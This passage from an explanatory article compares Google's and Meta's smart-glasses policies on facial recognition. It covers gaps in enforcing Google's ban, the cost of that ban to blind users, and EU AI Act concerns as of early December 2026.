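The two companies' glasses differ less in daily use than their policies suggest. Both companies say they hide faces from the assistant, and with either company's glasses, bystanders may get no signal that the assistant is using the camera. Google's glasses are not yet in shops, and no outside group appears to have tested their face covering as the Dutch association tested Meta's. Google's protection doesn't extend to ordinary photos and videos.

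It is also unclear how Google would enforce the ban against other developers. An app with the wearer's permission can receive pictures from the glasses through the standard camera software on an Android phone. Biometric Update found nothing in Google's documentation to show that the system would stop such an app from analysing faces, or cover faces in the pictures it passes on. It also found no explanation of how Google would police apps installed from outside its Play store. Biometric Update points out that these gaps do not prove that anyone can run facial recognition on the glasses.

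A written ban should still deter established companies, which would not want to lose their place in the store. It would do much less to stop a private project like the one the two Harvard students built with Meta's glasses in 2024. Google could rewrite its rules, just as Meta could change its app, but Google would be abandoning a public commitment, whereas Meta has made no such commitment about recognising acquaintances.

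### What the ban costs blind users

If a blind wearer of Google's glasses asks who is in the room, Gemini can't name anyone. It could presumably still count the people, describe their clothes and say where they are standing. With the faces covered, it couldn't tell the wearer whether someone is smiling or looking at them. That loss may be significant, since the visually impaired participants in Akter's study particularly wanted to know about expressions. It wouldn't affect people who mainly want a device to read text.

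The ban apparently applies to specialist apps too. A developer who let blind wearers of Google's glasses enrol their friends' faces, as Envision's glasses do, would seem to break the rules even if every friend had agreed. The restrictions that Biometric Update lists include no exception for accessibility.

Google could make an exception for approved apps with small galleries of people who have consented. But those apps would still have to scan strangers to find those people, so Google could no longer simply promise bystanders that its glasses won't run facial recognition on them. For glasses sold to everyone, the ban is probably the better starting point, because the studies of how much recognition helps blind people are still small and other devices already offer it. But Google has in effect asked blind customers to carry a second device, or do without, to reassure everyone else. It should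 at least say whether it considered blind customers.

### The position in early December 2026

Biometric Update reported that Meta still had not launched facial recognition on its glasses as of early December. Meta does not appear to have announced a launch date, a trial or a decision to cancel. Its September statement that it had made no final decision remained its clearest account of the feature's status. Its November assurance in Hong Kong about strangers is consistent with Bosworth's description and does not rule out recognizing acquaintances.

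On 1 December, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned that some biometric functions in glasses could be illegal under the EU's AI Act. She named remote identification, sorting people by biometric traits, and emotion recognition. A few days earlier, five governments, including those of France and Germany, had asked in a paper for particular scrutiny of facial recognition in consumer wearables.

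The act would not necessarily forbid what Bosworth described. Its ban on identifying people remotely in public in real time applies to law enforcement, though other remote identification can count as high-risk, which brings extra obligations. Its ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools, with limited exceptions, so it would not stop glasses from detecting laughing guests at a private dinner.

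A ruling in the Dutch case is due by 24 December. The judges may have to decide whether to believe Meta's account of what its glasses do with faces, though they do not have to rule on NameTag.
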